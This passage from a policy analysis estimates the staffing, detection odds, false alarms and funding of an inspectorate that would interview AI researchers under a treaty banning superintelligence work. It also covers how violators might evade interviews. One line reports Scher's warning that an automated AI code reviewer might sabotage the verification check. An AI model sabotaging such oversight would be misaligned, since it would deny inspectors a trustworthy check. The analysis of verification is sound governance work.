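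Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty could help an authoritarian government, since it centralises computing and tracks researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because the first people to build a superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten, could gain unrivalled power. This will persuade only readers who already think such a system is likely, since others would be accepting the tracking of scientists as protection against something they don't expect. The proposed safeguards, such as narrow powers and control by several countries, would be worth having whether or not superintelligence is likely.

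Scher and colleagues think punishments may need to be severe, and they suggest in a footnote that countries consider extending crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence. An interviewer who misreads a nervous engineer could therefore start a very serious case against her. Many innocent people would have reason to be nervous where the line between permitted and banned research is unclear.

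Baker and colleagues would protect ordinary researchers and small companies mainly by checking only very large computing projects. That protection weakens as research needs less computing power and inspectors have to follow the research onto personal computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is feasible and say it would be morally undesirable even if it were.

Some of the methods also work against each other. Software that records everything an employee does could show the employer who had contacted an inspector. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (Formosa Deportiva, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026, and that two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. One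 of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

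## Staffing interviews and audits of a growing AI workforce

An inspectorate that interviewed a tenth of the AI researchers it covered each year would need about 60 inspectors for a workforce of 20,000 and 600 for one of 200,000. Nobody has run such an inspectorate, so these figures rest entirely on assumptions, some of which affect the result far more than others.

### How many inspectors

The calculation multiplies the number of interviews by the time each one takes, then divides by the time an inspector can spend in the field:

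inspectors needed = N × f × w / D

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Covered workforce | 20,000 | Within the tens of thousands that Scher considers a reasonable estimate |
| f | Coverage rate | 10% a year | A round number |
| w | Inspector-days per interview | 3 | Two interviewers for half a day each, a day to prepare and a day to check the answers |
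| D | Field days per inspector | 100 a year | A little under half of a working year |

These values give 2,000 interviews and 6,000 inspector-days a year, or 60 inspectors.

The assumed number of field days per inspector is probably too high. IAEA inspectors spent about 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, and the agency regularly sends out about 275 of them, so the average is around 50 days each, including travel. At 50 days, the AI inspectorate would need 120 inspectors. It might need fewer if most of the people on its list worked in a few cities, because inspectors could live there.

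Interviewers would also need support staff. The IAEA's Department of Safeguards has about 3.2 staff for every inspector it regularly sends into the field. At that ratio, 60 interviewers would need an organisation of about 190 people, and 600 would need one of about 1,900. Some IAEA staff look after cameras or analyse samples, which interviewers wouldn't need, but they would need translators, lawyers and analysts to compare different people's answers.

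The inspectorate would have to divide its money and staff between interviews and other work. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors from the United States and China would have to be physically present to approve any training run above 10^22 operations, a hundredth of the size at which the ban begins. Inspectors would also need continuing access to the chips until remote monitoring became reliable.

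### The chance of catching a secret project

Suppose k people on the list know about a violation, and each has a chance s of giving it away in an interview, by confessing, slipping up or contradicting other evidence. An insider's chance of exposing the project in a given year is then f × s, because inspectors must first pick that person. The chance that at least one of them does so is

detection probability = 1 − (1 − f × s)^k

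Assuming 50 people know (k = 50) and s is 0.2, 10 percent coverage gives a detection probability of about 64 percent. If the same 60 inspectors face ten times as many people, coverage falls to 1 percent and the detection probability to about 10 percent.

The formula for sampling cans of plutonium works the same way. A secret AI project is the case that requires more inspectors, because the violation stays the same size while the population grows. To keep the same chance of detection, the inspectorate has to grow as fast as the workforce. In the next table, the workforce grows by an assumed 30 percent a year, while a budget that rises only with inflation pays for 60 inspectors throughout.

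| Year | People covered | Coverage with 60 inspectors | Detection probability | Inspectors needed for 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 10% | 64% | 60 |
| 3 | 44,000 | 4.6% | 37% | 132 |
| 5 | 74,000 | 2.7% | 24% | 223 |
| 9 | 212,000 | 0.9% | 9% | 636 |

The inspectorate's annual report would list 2,000 completed interviews every year.

The result also depends heavily on how many people know. Baker and colleagues counted the "core contributors" that companies named for three well-known models, which gives a rough idea of how many people an openly run project involves:

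| Insiders on the list | Detection at 10% coverage | Detection at 1% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 85 (as for GPT-4) | 82% | 16% |
| 222 (as for Llama 3) | 99% | 36% |
| 712 (as for Gemini) | Over 99% | 76% |

A project with as many insiders as Gemini would be hard to hide, even from an overstretched inspectorate. The counts also leave out people such as data centre, finance and procurement staff, some of whom would notice a large undeclared project. But a government that wanted secrecy would involve as few people as possible, and AI systems doing more of the engineering would help it manage with fewer.

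Only insiders on the list count towards k. If the inspectorate did not know about half of the 50 insiders, the chance of detection at 10 percent coverage would fall from 64 to 40 percent.

Nobody has measured s. At 10 percent coverage, the detection probability would be 22 percent if s were 0.05 instead of 0.2, and 92 percent if s were 0.5. Since the formula multiplies f by s, doubling s through better interviews would help as much as doubling the number of inspectors. An AI company could measure s cheaply before any treaty existed by asking a group of employees to hide a harmless project and seeing how often trained interviewers uncovered it. Volunteers with nothing to lose would probably lie less carefully than real violators, so the trial would give an upper limit on s.

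### Spending interviews on the people most likely to know

An inspectorate that can't interview more people can try to choose interviewees better. Suppose it has 60 inspectors, 2,000 interviews to allocate, and a list of 200,000 people ranked by skill and access to chips. If it gives 1,800 interviews to the top 20,000 people and the other 200 to everyone else, it covers 9 percent of the high-risk group and about 0.1 percent of the rest.

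The outcome depends on how many of the 50 insiders are in the high-risk group. The last column shows a more cautious plan that splits the interviews evenly between the two groups.

| Insiders in the high-risk group | No ranking | 1,800 interviews in the high-risk group | 1,000 interviews in the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 52% | 34% |
| 10% (the ranking is uninformative) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
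| None (violators stay out of it) | 10% | 1% | 5% |

With a good ranking of whom to interview, 60 inspectors do almost as well against 200,000 people as against 20,000. If violators know the ranking, they can recruit people who rank low, and the inspectorate does worse than if it had drawn names at random. Splitting the interviews evenly between ranked and random selection gives up part of the gain to limit this loss.

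The ranking would therefore have to be secret or use criteria that violators can't easily avoid. The best such criterion is a scarce skill. For example, a government that wanted to cheat on an agreement that relied on monitoring devices in or around AI chips would probably need experts in attacking hardware. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and another said that Europe has at least 200 serious ones. If we assume there are 600 worldwide, to allow for East Asia and undercounting, 18 inspectors could interview all of them every year. If a violation needed three of them and s is still 0.2, the chance of catching it would be 49 percent, and it wouldn't fall as the rest of the workforce grew. IAEA planners similarly give priority to steps shared by several routes to a weapon.

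This works only while few people have the skill and the violator needs it. A project that used unmonitored chips would not need it, because it would have no monitoring devices to defeat.

The inspectorate also can't rely on an employer's list of its relevant staff without verifying it. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the list against publications and social media, testing whether each person has the knowledge their job requires, and comparing team sizes with those at similar companies. If an employer sent impostors to interviews, the impostors could also report the deception.

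### Clearing false alarms

Inspectors would have to follow up every suspicious answer, most of which would come from innocent people. If a is the share of interviews that raise a false alarm and c is the inspector-days needed to clear one, each interview requires w + a × c inspector-days on average.

Suppose 5 percent of interviews raise a false alarm and each alarm takes 20 days to clear, because inspectors have to read records and interview colleagues. The average time per interview rises from three days to four. Sixty inspectors can then do only 1,500 interviews, so coverage of the 20,000 people falls to 7.5 percent and detection falls from 64 to 53 percent.

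In a year when a 50-person violation is under way, those 1,500 interviews would on average include about four insiders and produce less than one genuine alarm and 75 false ones. An interviewer who finds an answer suspicious should therefore assume the person is almost certainly innocent, which matters a great deal under an agreement with prison sentences.

Stricter questioning raises both true and false alarms. If inspectors treated more signs of nervousness as suspicious, s might double to 0.4 while the false alarm rate rose to 20 percent. The same staff could then conduct only 857 interviews. Detection would rise five percentage points to 58 percent, but the inspectorate would investigate 171 innocent people instead of 75.

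### Insiders who agree on a story

The detection formula assumes that insiders' answers are independent, but real insiders work together and may have the same coach.

Suppose the project's leaders have an even chance of coaching everyone well. If they succeed, no interviewed insider reveals the project, and if they fail, each one has a 0.4 chance of revealing it. The average s is still 0.2, but detection at 10 percent coverage falls from 64 to 44 percent. In an extreme case, there is an 80 percent chance that no insider reveals anything and a 20 percent chance that every interviewed insider reveals the project. Detection then can't exceed 20 percent, even if the inspectorate interviews everyone on the list every year. At 1 percent coverage, the extreme case only lowers detection from 10 to 8 percent, because inspectors interview so few insiders anyway.

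Extra interviews therefore become less valuable as coverage rises. An inspectorate that already covers a tenth of the workforce might do better to look for witnesses outside it, such as former employees, who no longer answer to the company's managers.

Agreeing on a narrow set of interview questions beforehand protects commercial secrets but also lets a violator coach staff on the answers. Inspectors could keep the topics narrow but vary the details, such as which week's chip use they ask about. They could also interview several members of a team at the same time so that nobody can warn the others.

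A violator could also keep most of the team ignorant. If only 10 of the 50 staff understand what they are building, k is 10 and the other 40 can truthfully say they know of no violation. Some of them might still notice a false figure if inspectors showed them their employer's declarations, but Baker and colleagues concede that enough secrecy and loyalty might defeat this check too.

### What the IAEA's methods become

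The IAEA's ceilings on inspection days rise with the square root of the amount of nuclear material, which allows large plants fewer inspection days per kilogram than small ones. A square-root rule would be a bad way to allocate interviews. If the inspectorate interviewed four times the square root of the number of covered staff at each employer, a company with 10,000 would get 400 interviews, or 4 percent coverage, and a start-up with 100 would get 40, or 40 percent. The chance of catching a 50-person violation would be 33 percent at the large company and 98 percent at the start-up. The violation is the same size in both places, so the number of interviews should rise in proportion to the number of staff.

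The square root makes more sense for work that needs a large fixed amount of staff time, such as posting auditors. The IAEA's experience suggests that permanent postings require many staff. It will probably need three more inspectors at all times at J-MOX, the Japanese fuel plant, and its officials told the GAO that this means hiring eight or nine. At that ratio, keeping two auditors at each of 30 organisations (an invented number) at all times would take about 170 posts, nearly three times the 60 interviewers. At 300 organisations it would take 1,700. Auditors who lived near the organisation and kept office hours would need fewer people to cover for them.

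Random selection carries over more easily, provided that inspectors draw the names themselves, announce them late and leave people in the draw after an interview. An employer with something to hide then has to coach everyone who knows about it, because any of them could be next. But a manager who hears that inspectors are coming could send two people who know to a conference, much as a nuclear operator could hide a theft of material on a shelf that inspectors never reach. Inspectors should therefore interview absent people as soon as they return and not replace them with colleagues.

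Picking a few employers at random and interviewing many people at each would save travel, but it usually lowers the chance of detection. If inspectors visited one employer in five and interviewed half the staff there, they would almost certainly catch a 50-person violation at an employer they visited, but their overall chance of catching it would be 20 percent. Spreading the same number of interviews over all the employers would raise that chance to 64 percent.

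The instruments would be automated code reviewers instead of cameras. Programmers already use such tools to find bugs and security flaws, and Scher thinks developers could adapt some of them. He also warns that an automated reviewer might try to sabotage the check.

The amount of staff time saved depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose each of the 20,000 researchers makes five changes to code every working day, or 23 million changes a year. If the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 and a reviewer needs an hour for each, the work takes about 14 full-time reviewers. If it wrongly flags one in 100, the work takes 144. Ten times as many researchers would need ten times as many reviewers, so the software reduces the staff needed per researcher, but the total still grows with the workforce. If AI systems wrote most of the code, the number of changes could also rise without any new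 researchers.

Two other proposals in Scher's catalogue resemble the mailbox in which fuel plants declared items before they knew whether an inspector would come. Organisations could register their research plans in advance and keep a cryptographically signed record of their code that would show any later changes. Inspectors could then pick a few projects at random and compare the plan, the code and the staff's answers. This would take far less time than reading everything, but it would not reveal work that the organisation left out of both records.

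Scher and Thiergart found that most of the verification methods they reviewed still needed years of research, but that more physical access could often substitute for them. An agreement signed soon would therefore probably need the most inspectors per researcher in its first years.

Shared inspection could cut the number of international interviewers from 60 to six if each country's own agency conducted the 2,000 interviews and international inspectors repeated 200 of them. If the national agencies were honest and competent, the chance of detecting a hidden project would stay at about 64 percent. If an agency was helping to hide the project, only the repeated interviews could expose it, and the chance would fall to about 10 percent. A second interview is also less informative than a second measurement of a can of plutonium, because the person has had a chance to practise.

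American and Chinese inspectors could share interviews as the IAEA and Euratom share measurements. One inspector from each country could attend every interview, which fits the assumption of two interviewers. But neither government would accept the other's work on its own researchers, so the inspectors could share a transcript but would probably have to draw separate conclusions.

**Planning by state** would allow fewer interviews in countries where inspectors had good evidence that nobody was running a secret project. If 30 percent of the covered workforce lived in such countries, halving coverage there would free nine of the 60 inspectors. The evidence would be hard to get because many useful experiments need only a few chips, and a country could start a secret project faster than it could build a reprocessing plant.

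An AI inspectorate could also plan by person, as in the ranking above, but that would be more contentious than planning by state. A decade after the IAEA tried to explain its state plans, officials from one country told the GAO that they still saw no clear, quantifiable criteria behind them. Governments would probably object more strongly to a secret score for each of their scientists. The inspectorate could borrow the IAEA's rule against judging intentions, and rank people by skills and access but never by opinions, nationality or religion.

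### People are not material

The IAEA can draw up a material balance because nuclear material doesn't appear or disappear without a physical cause. No such balance exists for expertise, because a researcher who explains a new training method to a colleague still knows it. Someone with a general degree can also become an AI engineer without any inspector noticing. Baker and colleagues rate computing as a relatively specialised input to AI, with a relatively large physical footprint. They rate people as only somewhat specialised, because many people can learn the skills and those who have them also do other work.

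Monitoring researchers has no counterpart to IAEA seals either. A researcher whom inspectors cleared in March can join a secret project in April, so past interviews do not reduce the inspectorate's workload for long.

Researchers also change jobs. If 15 percent do so every year (an assumption), the inspectorate has to update 3,000 entries on a list of 20,000 just to know where people work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, as a precedent for this kind of tracking. The center relied on paying scientists as well as knowing where they were, and similar payments may be more useful than another interview if an agreement has put thousands of AI researchers out of work.

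Finally, interviews involve people, who, unlike plutonium, can refuse to cooperate, ask for a lawyer or be harmed by a false accusation. An engineer might reasonably object to answering a foreign official's questions every year, and some countries' courts might support her. Each safeguard that protects her, such as an observer, limits on the questions or a right of appeal, makes an interview take longer. If each interview took five inspector-days instead of three, the inspectorate would need 100 inspectors instead of 60.

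Unlike material, however, people can volunteer information. If each of the 50 insiders has a 1 percent chance of contacting the inspectorate in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 percent. That chance is the same whether the agreement covers 20,000 people or 200,000, because it depends only on the insiders. If each insider's chance is 2 percent, the combined chance is 64 percent, which matches the figure for 60 inspectors conducting 2,000 interviews.

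Baker and colleagues propose regular visits to the inspectorate's office, which would make it easier for people to volunteer information. Suppose each person comes once a year and a visit takes a tenth of an inspector-day. Inspectors who don't travel might work 200 days a year, so ten could see all 20,000 people and 100 could see 200,000. The visits would match the interviews if only 2 percent of insiders disclosed something. An inspectorate could see everyone briefly and keep long interviews for a random sample and for people whose answers were inconsistent, much as the IAEA uses quick checks on many cans of nuclear material and laboratory analysis on a few.

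These chances aren't independent either. A vetted team of believers might have no one willing to talk, however large it is. Rewards could persuade some people to talk, but they could also attract invented allegations. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when inspectors can confirm a report independently. This deters invented reports, but inspectors still have to investigate the ones they receive.

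### Paying for the inspectors

The IAEA spent $160.6 million from its regular budget on safeguards in 2022, according to the GAO, or about $584,000 for each inspector it regularly sent into the field. At that rate, an AI inspectorate with 60 interviewers would cost about $35 million a year, and one with 600 would cost $350 million, more than twice the IAEA's safeguards budget. The IAEA's spending includes equipment and laboratories, so this rate may overstate the cost of an organisation that mostly interviews people.

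Governments could easily afford either sum, but they could also have afforded more IAEA inspectors. Any source of funding would need to cover the necessary posts even after ten years of growth.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would fund the regular budget through dues from the members of the Executive Council, on a scale that the council sets. Since the first members would be the United States and China, no other country would have to agree to an increase, and an AI inspectorate might avoid the bargaining that has held back the IAEA's budget.

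But it would also depend entirely on two governments that were late with their IAEA dues in 2023. Either could stop interviews of its own researchers by withholding its payment, or keep the budget flat by refusing to approve a larger one. A promise to adjust the budget for inflation would not be enough either. In 2022 the IAEA calculated that it needed a 9.9 percent price adjustment to keep its 2023 budget constant in real terms, but its members approved 4.9 percent.

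The treaty could reduce both risks by setting a minimum coverage rate and tying dues to the size of the covered workforce, so that the budget would rise with the workforce unless the parties agreed to change the formula. It could also require each party to deposit a year's dues in advance. These rules could not force a government to pay, but a party that wanted fewer interviews would have to say so openly, whereas the IAEA's members can limit inspections by leaving the budget unchanged.

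Fees on developers would grow with the industry. At $35 million for 20,000 people, the charge per person would be about $1,750, and it would stay the same at 200,000 people with the same coverage. Companies should pay into a common fund and have no say in which inspectors they get, to avoid the conflict of interest in hiring their own evaluators.

A fee per person would give companies a reason to leave people off the list, which would undermine the interviews the fee paid for. A fee per chip would be safer because inspectors would be counting the chips anyway. But if the ban cut frontier research to a small fraction of its earlier level, companies might earn much less from AI and have fewer chips to be charged for, while their former researchers stayed on the list. Fees would therefore suit an agreement that regulates a growing industry better than one that shuts part of it down.

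Voluntary contributions are the least suitable way to fund interviewers. The IAEA won't use them for inspectors because they aren't guaranteed. They also come from few donors. The United States gave $89.8 million of the $118.5 million in voluntary cash that the IAEA received in 2022, or 76 percent. An AI inspectorate's largest donor might well be one of the two countries with the most researchers to inspect.

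In 2022 voluntary contributions paid for 35 cost-free experts and 24 junior professional officers in the IAEA's safeguards programme, none of them inspectors. An AI inspectorate could similarly use donations to develop code-review software, test interview methods and train staff. Donations could also pay for informants' rewards, which are occasional and due only after inspectors confirm a violation. If donations stopped, the inspectorate would fall behind on its software and might have to cut rewards, but it would still have its interviewers.
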